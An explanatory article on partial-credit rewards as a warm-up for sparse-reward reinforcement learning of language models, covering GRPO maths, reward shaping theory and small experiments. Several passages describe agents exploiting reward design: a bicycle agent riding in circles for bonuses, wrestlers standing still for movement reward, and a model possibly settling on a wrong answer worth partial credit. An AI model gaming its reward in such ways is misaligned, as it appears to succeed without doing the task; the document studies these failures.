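# Partial-credit rewards as a warm-up for sparse-reward reinforcement learning: when they help and when they saturate

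## Why training stalls when every attempt scores zero, and what partial credit changes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with unit tests, which run the code on given inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The reward on these tasks is usually all or nothing, so a program that passes nineteen of its twenty tests earns 0, the same as one that passes none.

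An all-or-nothing reward makes sense because a program that is 95% right is often useless. But when the model never solves a task, every attempt earns 0, so the rewards give the algorithm no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. One remedy is to warm up the model with partial credit, for example in proportion to the tests passed, and return to the all-or-nothing reward once complete solutions start to appear. In some experiments, the model then solves tasks it couldn't solve before. In others, the warm-up changes nothing, or the model keeps earning partial credit without ever solving the task.

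### A single training step

Much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) describes how it works. For each problem, the model writes a group of complete answers, often eight or sixteen, called attempts or rollouts. A checker scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then changes the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The model is never shown a correct answer, so it learns only from its own attempts.

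For code, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the two rewards that matter most here. Suppose problem x has K tests, and let sₖ(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate of the program is

r(x, y) = (s₁(y) + s₂(y) + … + s_K(y)) / K

The pass-rate reward is r(x, y). The full-pass reward is 1 if r(x, y) = 1 and 0 otherwise, and the full-pass rate, p, is the share of attempts that score 1. The full-pass reward expresses the true objective because it is the one developers care about. A surrogate reward is one they optimise in its place because it gives more frequent signal.

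GRPO turns rewards into advantages. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sign of the advantage decides whether the attempt becomes more or less probable, and its size decides by how much. Older algorithms train a second network, the value network, to predict what score to expect; GRPO lets the group average do that job. Implementations differ in how they compute σ, and some leave the division out.

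Dividing by σ gives rare successes a large weight. If one attempt in sixteen passes everything, its advantage under the full-pass reward is about 3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. The algorithm can therefore learn a good deal from a single success, but getting the first one is difficult.

A related quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts fully succeeds. For a model with full-pass rate p on a problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it without bias, Li and colleagues sample n programs, count the c that pass every test, and compute

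pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success among sixteen samples, the estimate of pass@4 is 0.25.

### When the whole group fails

Suppose every attempt in a group earns 0. The mean is then 0, so every rᵢ − μ and every advantage is 0. Without ε, the formula would be 0 divided by 0. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The problem's contribution to the update is the sum of each attempt's advantage times the direction that would make that attempt more likely, so it is also zero. Some versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EP-GRPO* that only this penalty still acts in such groups, and it carries no information about the task.

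A group in which every attempt succeeds also has zero advantages, but this is much less of a worry. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-fail group as the central case because the model has not yet produced a successful attempt to learn from.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G independent attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴳ, or 1 minus pass@G. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *I-SDPO* that for sixteen attempts this chance is about 18.5% at p = 0.1 and 2.8% at p = 0.2. For the same group size, it rises to 85% at p = 0.01 and 98.4% at p = 0.001. Doubling the group to 32 at p = 0.001 only lowers it to 96.8%, and an even chance of seeing at least one success takes nearly 700 attempts. When every attempt fails in practically every group, training is in the all-zero region, and the full-pass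 reward gives no update.

A model can score zero on every attempt even if it often meets individual requirements. Suppose a problem has ten requirements and the model meets each one half the time, independently of the others. On average it meets 50% of them, but the probability that it meets all ten in one attempt is 0.5¹⁰, or just under 0.001.

Real requirements are rarely independent, so the collapse is less steep than this, but it still happens. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on long tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Agents pass 70.2% of steps that follow a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that follow a failed one. Over a task, the share of steps passed falls from 40.7% to 27.8%, while the share of runs that have passed every step so far falls from 34.9% to 9.0%. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks are not solved by any model.

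### How common the problem is

In the best recent measurement, Koyluoglu had the small open model Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times each before training. The model failed every attempt on 34.3% of the problems and solved another 17.1% every time, so about half the problems could not have produced an update because all eight attempts earned the same reward. During training, the share of groups with identical rewards fell as groups grew, from 62% with four attempts per problem to 48% with eight and 37% with sixteen, but it was still 31% with thirty-two.

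The slow decline makes sense when the pool contains problems of very different difficulty. If half the problems have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, the average full-pass rate is 0.1. At sixteen attempts, the formula above would predict 18.5% all-fail groups from that average. The true figure is 51%, and larger groups can't bring it below 50%.

Other measurements vary with the model and the problems:

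| Source | Setting | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B, programming, 8 attempts | identical rewards | 68% |
| Yu and colleagues | mathematics training run, 8 attempts | identical rewards | 58.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, biology questions, 16 attempts | all attempts wrong | about 22% early, 3% late |

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made no correct attempts on more than 35% of problems during training. At that rate, a developer has to sample about one and a half times as many problems to keep the same number of useful ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

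Training sometimes fixes this by itself, because learning on easier problems can carry over to harder ones. Koyluoglu cites a run with search agents in which about a fifth of the queries went from identical rewards to varied ones. The biology figures in the table show a larger improvement, but that method trains on all-fail groups by having the model imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution, so the figures don't show what GRPO would achieve alone. But in the run by Yu and colleagues, the share of identical-reward groups rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. Their count includes groups where every attempt succeeded as well as groups where every attempt failed, so some of the rise may come from problems that the model had learned to solve every time.

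In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 46,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps and tracked how many problems had no successful attempt. That number stopped falling after roughly 150 steps. Giving the model a second round of attempts at those problems did not fix this. The number kept falling when the second round included hints built from the model's own earlier wrong answers, so the problems were not entirely beyond the model.

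Developers can also avoid the hard problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses a full-pass reward on up to 50 tests per programming problem and keeps only problems that a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, solves at least once. This shows that a problem is solvable, but not that the model in training will ever solve it. Koyluoglu's own method goes further by predicting which problems will produce varied rewards before attempting them. This saves a lot of computation, but the method selects almost none of the problems that the untrained model never solved. Getting an update from a problem where p = 0 requires changing the reward or the attempts, because problem selection alone can't produce one.

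### The same four failures, scored twice

Take four programs, none of which passes all five of its tests.

| Tests passed | Full-pass reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.34 |

Under the full-pass reward, every program scores zero, so the group gives no training signal. Under the pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √0.05, about 0.224. The best program is 0.3 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.3 / 0.224 = 1.34. A pass rate 0.1 from the mean gives an advantage of magnitude 0.45. (Koyluoglu uses the sample standard deviation, which lowers these values to 1.16 and 0.39.) The update makes programs like the fourth more likely and programs like the first less likely.

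These advantages are purely relative. Dividing all four pass rates by ten would leave the last column unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, so a program that passes 6% of its tests is reinforced as strongly as one that passes 60%, provided the other three are worse.

Failed attempts often contain work worth rewarding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The median failed run passed 86% of its target tests. In mathematics, Yu and colleagues had a language model judge individual reasoning steps without seeing the final answer, and it rated 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions as correct. The full-pass reward gives this work no credit, and if another attempt in the group succeeds, training discourages it.

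Partial credit brings much of this variation into the update. Among the groups in which Li and colleagues found at least two distinct pass-rate rewards, 77.5% had three or more. In contest programming, *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes two failing programs that differ by one hard test and get different rewards only under partial credit. When Koyluoglu trained a financial research agent on the share of rubric criteria its reports met, only 1.1% of groups had identical rewards.

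### Where the extra signal comes from

A pass rate comes directly from a checker. Running five tests on a program gives five results, even if no attempt has ever passed all five.

Some other dense signals depend on how often attempts succeed. Process advantage verifiers, as Yu and colleagues describe them, score each step of a solution by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. One way to estimate that probability is to sample many continuations from a given point and count the correct ones. If no continuation sampled before or after a step is correct, both estimates are 0 and the step gets no credit, even if it was sensible. Finishing a partial solution can be easier than solving the problem from scratch, so this signal may still work at values of p too low for the full-pass reward. Deep inside the all-zero region, however, the continuations fail too, so a warm-up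 cannot rely on this signal to produce the first success.

A judge model can give credit even when the model in training fails, but its judgements can be wrong in ways that a unit test's result on its own input cannot. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a model on 1,758 hard mathematics problems and compared three rewards: the answer key, a judge's credit for individual steps, and the answer key with step credit added for failed attempts. The combination gave the best accuracy on the hardest test problems, 52.1%. Step credit alone did worse than the answer key alone on these problems.

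### The same maximum by a different path

On a solvable problem, the pass-rate reward and the full-pass reward both reach their maximum of 1 only when an attempt passes every test. A model that maximised its expected pass rate would therefore solve the problem every time. In that sense the pass-rate reward is harmless, unlike a reward for something merely associated with success, such as producing code that runs.

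But training climbs toward the maximum in small steps from wherever the model starts, and each step depends on the attempts the model currently writes. Suppose a full solution finally appears in a group with pass rates of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Under the full-pass reward, the solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Under the pass-rate reward, the solution gets 1.43 and the program at 0.6 gets 0.39, so training makes that incomplete program more likely instead of less likely.

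Whether this does harm depends on the incomplete program. If a small repair would complete it, making it more likely probably makes the full solution more likely too. But if its approach can never pass the remaining tests, the model is learning the wrong approach.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse the danger mathematically. The simplest version of their model has one problem and a finite list of possible outputs, each with a score (a logit) that determines its probability. During training, an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, so for the same positive advantage, more common outputs gain faster. Suppose a full solution has reward 1 and probability 0.001, one half-right answer has reward 0.5 and probability 0.1, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers worth 0. The average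 reward is 0.051, so the full solution has an advantage of 0.949 and the half-right answer has an advantage of 0.449. Yet the half-right answer's logit grows about 47 times as fast. Since probabilities add up to 1, the full solution at first becomes *less* likely, even though its advantage is positive.

Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. The model first shifts most of its probability to the mediocre output, and once nearly all attempts look alike, the updates become tiny. This early shift need not block progress if the two outputs' features point in the same direction, but if they point in opposite directions, training may never reach the best output.

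They also tested the idea on a real model, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the full-pass reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one under partial credit but both under the full-pass reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But in further runs with very unequal constraints, the model sometimes learned both quickly under partial credit, even where the full-pass reward failed.

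They advise considering a reward for full correctness alone when partly correct outputs are much more common than fully correct ones, as long as the model has some non-zero chance of producing a fully correct one. For GRPO, a non-zero chance is not enough. The theory assumes exact gradients, in which even a one-in-a-million solution contributes a little to every update, whereas a group of sixteen attempts will almost never contain it. The full-pass reward can only outperform partial credit if the success rate p is high enough for successes to show up in the groups. At p = 0.001, 98.4% of groups contain no success, so a developer may have to use partial credit to make any progress, despite some risk of a detour toward partly correct outputs.

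## Simulated wrestlers: a movement reward faded out in favour of winning

Researchers used temporary rewards to get past the all-zero region well before anyone trained language models this way. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, a mostly OpenAI team, published an early example, including the schedule, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They trained simulated bodies to compete in games of physical skill, first rewarding basic movement and then fading that reward to zero so that only the result of the game counted.

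Each game puts two bodies in a 3D physics simulator. The bodies are either four-legged "ants" with eight motorised joints or humanoids with seventeen.

| Game | How to win |
|---|---|
| Run to Goal | reach the far side before the opponent does |
| You Shall Not Pass | one player reaches the far side; the other blocks it and stays standing |
| Sumo | knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring |
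| Kick and Defend | one player scores a penalty kick; the other stops it |

A win generally earns 1,000 points and a loss earns −1,000. In Run to Goal, both players get −1,000 if neither reaches its goal. An untrained humanoid moves its joints at random and can't stand, so practically every early match ends this way, and a constant −1,000 is as useless for training as a constant 0.

### The fade

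Bansal and colleagues' remedy was to mix two rewards. At time step t of a match that ends at step T, a player receives

rₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·R if t = T, and rₜ = α·sₜ otherwise

where sₜ is the movement reward, R is the result of the match, and α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first part of training. At the very start, winning is worth nothing. Halfway through the fade, both rewards have half their full weight.

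The movement reward differs by game. A sumo humanoid earns 5 points for every step in which its body is above a certain height and loses 5 otherwise. It also loses points for its distance from the centre of the ring, and small amounts for effort and hard impacts. A kicker earns points for moving forward and staying upright, and loses points for its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal. The researchers adapted these terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights.

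The fade lasted 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Each iteration used 409,600 time steps of play, so the shorter fade covered about 205 million steps. The fade typically took up 10–15% of training, and for the rest the agents were rewarded only for match results.

By the end of training, humanoids blocked runners with a raised arm, runners ducked under it, and kickers feinted left and right before shooting. No movement term rewarded these behaviours. The skills also carried over to a test with no opponent, in which simulated wind pushed the agent around. At the weakest force, an agent trained at sumo stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for one trained only to walk.

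### What happened without the fade

For Sumo and Kick and Defend, the researchers also trained agents with the movement reward kept at full strength throughout and added to the match result. At various points in training, they played these agents against agents trained with the fade, 800 games at a time. The agents trained with the fade won by a clear margin. Without the fade, sumo players learned to stand and move toward the centre of the ring, and defenders stayed upright without defending. Kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, which a defender trained with the fade could easily stop.

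A rough calculation with the published rewards shows how this could happen. Training discounts later rewards, so a point earned t steps from now counts as γᵗ points, with γ = 0.995. A humanoid that earns 5 points per step for standing, and stands forever, therefore collects a discounted total of 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000 points, the same as for an immediate win. The calculation leaves out the distance and effort terms and assumes that two humanoids can either stand until a draw at step 500 or fight until one wins at step 100.

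| Outcome | Movement reward kept | Match result only |
|---|---|---|
| Win at step 100 | 1,000 | 606 |
| Draw at step 500 | 837 | −82 |
| Loss at step 100 | −212 | −606 |

Winning is the best outcome in both columns. But with the movement reward in place, fighting is only worthwhile for a humanoid with at least an 87% chance of winning, compared with 43% when the match result is the only reward. The movement reward therefore gives a learner that is still bad at fighting little incentive to start.

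The experiment gives better support for fading out the movement reward than for adding it. Bansal and colleagues report that agents could not begin learning without the reward, but they give figures only for fading it out versus keeping it. They also helped the agents in other ways. In Kick and Defend, for example, the kicker failed to learn when the starting positions varied a lot from the start, so they increased the variation gradually.

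Self-play matters here too. After the fade, each agent trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, so it usually had some chance of winning and some of losing. In humanoid sumo, agents trained only against the latest version won 25% of their games against the other agents in the comparison, while agents trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. A programming problem with fixed tests, by contrast, doesn't get easier for a weak model. If the full-pass rate is still practically zero when the warm-up ends, the all-or-nothing reward is as useless as it was at the start.

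### Bonuses that cannot change the best strategy

Could a developer choose an extra reward that is safe to leave in place? This question long predates the work on simulated wrestlers. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described building up complex behaviour in animals from simple actions.

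The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded riding toward the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

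Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal worth 100 points. Each step that doesn't reach the goal loses 1 point. If each step toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back gains 2 − 1 = 1 point. Another round trip before finishing always raises the total, so the best strategy never reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

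Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. For each move from state s to state s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The set of optimal strategies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus can change the best strategy in some environments.

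The proof works by showing that the bonus lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Adding up the bonuses over a whole episode gives the same result more directly. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does this for an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻¹F(s_{N−1}, s_N) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

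The first bonus contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. All the other intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The episode starts at s₀, so the agent's actions can affect only the last term, which contains Φ(s_N). Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends.

His counterexample has two possible endings, one worth 100 points and one worth nothing. If the good ending has a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, then without discounting, the agent earns 110 points for the good ending and 1,000 for the worthless one.

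The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning, which depends on how well the potential measures progress. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that there is rarely a straight path to the goal, so straight-line distance, an obvious choice of potential, is an imperfect measure. Zhang keeps that distance in the reward but adds a second measure of closeness, learned from a graph of the states the agent has visited. Adding this measure substantially improved two existing methods on simulated navigation tasks.

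### Why the guarantee does not cover partial credit for an answer

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the episode ends when the answer ends. Replacing the full-pass reward with the pass-rate reward amounts to adding a bonus at the end of the episode. The bonus is 0.6 for a program that passes three of its five tests and 0 for one that passes none.

A potential-based bonus can't do this. Developers usually don't discount within an answer, so γ = 1, and the bonuses for any answer must add up to −Φ(s₀). Both programs answer the same prompt, so both would get the same total. Setting the potential of a finished program equal to its pass rate would give the right bonus but would break Grześ's rule about final states.

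A bonus that satisfied the theorem would be useless for GRPO in its usual form. It would add the same constant to every score in a group, leaving every advantage unchanged, so a group of failed attempts would still produce no update. Partial credit works because it ranks failures, and a potential-based bonus can't change the ranking of complete answers to the same prompt.

Potential-based bonuses help algorithms that learn from individual steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. A good potential therefore gives these algorithms better starting estimates, but GRPO doesn't benefit in this way because it doesn't use such estimates.

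The pass-rate and full-pass rewards have the same maximum on solvable problems, but they can rank imperfect approaches differently. Suppose one approach passes every test in 30% of attempts and fails them all otherwise, while another always passes 60% of the tests and never all of them. The first scores higher on the full-pass reward, 0.3 to 0, but the second scores higher on the pass-rate reward, 0.6 to 0.3. A potential-based bonus would have preserved the full-pass ranking of these and all other approaches.

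### The opposite order

Some researchers have argued for starting with the sparse reward instead. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) took inspiration from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue specific goals. Their agents first received a reward only for reaching a goal, and later also received a bonus based on their distance from it. *From Sparse to Dense*, the follow-up by Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), added tests in Minecraft mazes.

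Both studies compared this order with its reverse and with keeping one reward throughout. They tried three switch times, all in the first part of training. The table gives average scores from the 2025 study, with the earliest switch first. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Dense to sparse | Sparse to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0 | 64.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 |
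| Pole on a cart reaching a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 |
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 |

Sparse-to-dense has the best score on every task, but much of its advantage depends on choosing the right switch time. On the robot arm, two of the three switch times scored less than two points above the dense reward alone, far less than the variation between runs. On the lunar lander, the middle switch time gave the worst result for that task, with very large variation between runs. The maze results are more convincing because all three switch times beat every alternative.

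Park and colleagues suggest that dense-to-sparse scored zero on the robot arm because early dense rewards bias the agent and make it harder to adapt later. A simpler explanation is that the warm-up was too short. The switch to the sparse reward came after 1,000 to 3,000 of 25,000 episodes, or at most 1.5 million steps of practice, compared with about 205 million for the wrestlers. If the arm still couldn't reach its target by then, it would have earned no sparse reward to learn from.

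Starting with a sparse reward also makes more sense for these agents than for a language model in the all-zero region. The algorithms used for the tasks in the table encourage varied actions even when no reward arrives, and the one used for the robot arm stores past experience and trains on it again later. A sparse first phase can therefore collect useful experience even if the agent never succeeds. With GRPO and a full-pass reward, a model that never succeeds would stay essentially unchanged during this phase, which would only delay the switch to partial credit.

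Ending training on the dense reward is less risky in these tasks too. The agents still receive the reward for reaching the goal, and the distance bonus is close to the form in the theorem, except that the published algorithm doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends. But the potential is highest at the goal, so the leftover term mostly rewards finishing there.

Park and colleagues have weaker evidence for their explanation of the benefit than for the benefit itself. They argue that the switch leads training to "wide minima", solutions that still work when the network's parameters change slightly. But on the robot arm, the sparse-only agent had the widest minimum by their measure and never reached the target. They attribute this to the lack of useful updates.

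### How long should the fade last?

According to *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko later extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, and Grześ's condition on final states still applies. A developer who meets that condition can therefore fade a potential-based bonus at any speed without changing the best strategy. The wrestlers' movement reward is not potential-based, so until α reaches zero, the mixed reward can favour a different strategy than the match result alone would. By then the agent may have learned habits that are hard to undo.

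There is much less experimental evidence about the best schedule. Bansal and colleagues report only one fade length for each game and don't compare a gradual fade with an abrupt switch. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that the best switch time varied between tasks, and listed the lack of an automatic way to find it as a limitation. The 2025 study still leaves such a method to future work. In all these experiments the change came at a fixed point in training, whether or not the agent had begun to succeed. The language-model experiment on Manufactoria puzzles switched abruptly to the full-pass reward after about 100 steps of partial credit.

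## A sentence the model never produces: rewarding closeness to the target

The simulated wrestlers all began with almost no chance of winning, so their training could not show how low a success rate has to be before partial credit becomes necessary. In August 2026, researchers tested this on language models using a task with only one right answer, reproducing a particular line from a film exactly. They sampled each model 10,000 times to measure how often it already produced the line, and used fine-tuning to raise or lower that probability before reinforcement learning began.

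The four models came from Alibaba's open Qwen family and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three versions of each: the original, one fine-tuned to make the line more likely, and one fine-tuned to suppress it.

### All or nothing for one line

The full-pass reward was 0 for an attempt without the line and 1 for the line on its own. Extra text around the line lowered the reward, but never below 0.5. The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after training.

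| Model | Raised | Original | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The original Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Such a plateau is expected when successes are rare. In groups of eight attempts, for example, a model with a 3.52% success rate would have at least one success in about a quarter of its groups, compared with only about 4% of groups at a 0.48% success rate. Each success makes the next one more likely, so learning speeds up.

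Size did not help. The original Qwen3-8B was the largest model and never learned the line, because it never produced it.

The researchers count the original Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but it did reach 10%, almost three times Qwen2-7B's starting rate, and might well have learned the line in a longer run. Starting at 0.5% rather than 3.5% may therefore mostly mean a longer wait. Models that never succeed in 10,000 samples are a harder case, because their success rate is probably below 0.03%.

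### Paying for each edit saved

The researchers then replaced the full-pass reward with one based on edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If D is the distance between an attempt and the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is

r = 1 − D / n

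Suppose the target is "I'll be back", which has twelve characters including spaces.

| Attempt | Edits needed | Edit-distance reward | Full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll be home | 4 | 1 − 4/12 = 0.67 | 0 |
| I will be back | 3 | 1 − 3/14 = 0.79 | 0 |
| I'll be bark | 1 | 1 − 1/12 = 0.92 | 0 |
| I'll be back | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second attempt needs three edits: delete the first space, delete the "w" and change the "i" to an apostrophe.

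With the new reward, the original Qwen3-1.7B ended up producing the line 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% under the full-pass reward. The original Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.71%. Qwen2-7B got above 98% with either reward. But the original Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, and none of the suppressed models learned the line.

Edit distance didn't help the models that started at zero, probably because training can only reinforce strings that the model writes. Changing "I'll be home" to "I'll be back" one character at a time goes through strings such as "I'll be bame", which a language model hardly ever produces. So even if every edit would raise the reward, the model may never write the next string it needs. Long answers also keep the reward low. If the target line has 40 characters and the answer has 400, matching the line takes at least 360 deletions, so the reward can't exceed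 0.1.

### Close enough

The version of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised starting probability produced the exact line less often after training on edit distance than after training on the full-pass reward. The researchers suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to produce the exact line rather than a close approximation.

Their training objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, shows how this could happen. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of output y, and c sets the strength of the penalty, the model that best satisfies this objective gives y a probability proportional to

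π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / c)

An exact copy of a 40-character line earns an edit-distance reward of 1, and a near miss with one wrong character earns 0.975. If both are equally likely at the start and c = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the ideal model would write the exact line only e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as often as the near miss. Under the full-pass reward, the gap is 1 instead of 0.025, so the ratio is e^20, or about 485 million. Both rewards are highest for the same string, but with a penalty for drift, only the full-pass reward practically eliminates the near miss.

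The obvious remedy is to switch back to the full-pass reward once the line starts to appear. The researchers didn't try this; each run used one reward from start to finish. Switching would probably have worked for Qwen3-1.7B, because at a success rate of 48.8%, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain at least one success. The fine-tuned version of the same model had also gone from 14% to 98.7% on the full-pass reward alone.

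### A faithful surrogate

A surrogate reward is faithful if raising it also brings the model closer to the true objective. Rewarding a low edit distance to a known sentence is about as faithful as a surrogate can be. From any wrong string, some single edit raises the reward and leaves one fewer edit to make, so a high-scoring string is never a dead end. By contrast, a program that passes most of its tests may use a method that can never pass the rest.

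Even this surrogate stalled at about half for one model and at zero for others. Faithfulness depends only on the strings, not on how likely the model is to write them or how strongly training will favour the last edit.

An edit-distance reward also requires knowing the exact target in advance. A developer who has the target could simply fine-tune the model on it, as the researchers did to raise the starting probabilities. Edit distance is useful here because it allows a clean experiment, but few developers would need it to teach a model a known sentence.

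### One competition problem in five parts

The researchers' other task required some reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so one of the two brackets must be zero. The first case gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67. Both include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

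A language model with 32 billion parameters judged which of five components each attempt contained:

| Component | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds how x and y are related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the overlap at (0, 0) | 0.25 |

The correct answer earned 1 regardless of the components. The answer 118, which comes from forgetting the overlap, earned 0.6, as did a wrong answer with all five components. An attempt lost 0.3 for repeating itself without making progress and 0.5 for not stating an answer in the required format, but the reward could not fall below 0. The researchers made later components worth more because they worried that if every component earned equal credit, the model might do three steps and stop.

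They again compared three versions of the model, this time with 128 attempts each.

| | Raised | Original | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| After full-pass reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit raised the original model's correct attempts from 5 to 118 out of 128. Its correct solutions combined steps differently from the derivation the researchers had used for fine-tuning. As with the film line, no run switched rewards. Switching was less necessary here because a correct answer earned at least 0.4 more than any wrong one, a much larger gap than the one between the exact sentence and a near miss.

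The full-pass result suggests that 3.5% is not a general threshold. The original model started at 3.92% on this problem, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the film line, but the full-pass reward raised it only to 10.2%.

The suppressed model never gave the correct answer, but under partial credit its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The researchers take this as evidence that it relearned the intermediate steps. However, 0.6 is also the most a wrong answer can earn, and the model could earn it by always answering 118. The published averages don't show whether it did. Once every attempt earns 0.6, the advantages within a group are all zero again, which is a clear case of saturation with the full-pass rate still at zero.

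### How far one sentence and one problem can go

The researchers argue against a common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it can already do. Their results support the narrower claim that partial credit can make a rare success common much faster than the full-pass reward can. Each model that learned had already succeeded before training: 48 times in 10,000 for Qwen3-1.7B on the film line, and 5 times in 128 for the original model on the AIME problem. At the latter rate, pass@128 is about 99%. All six models that had never succeeded in the initial tests failed to learn under partial credit too.

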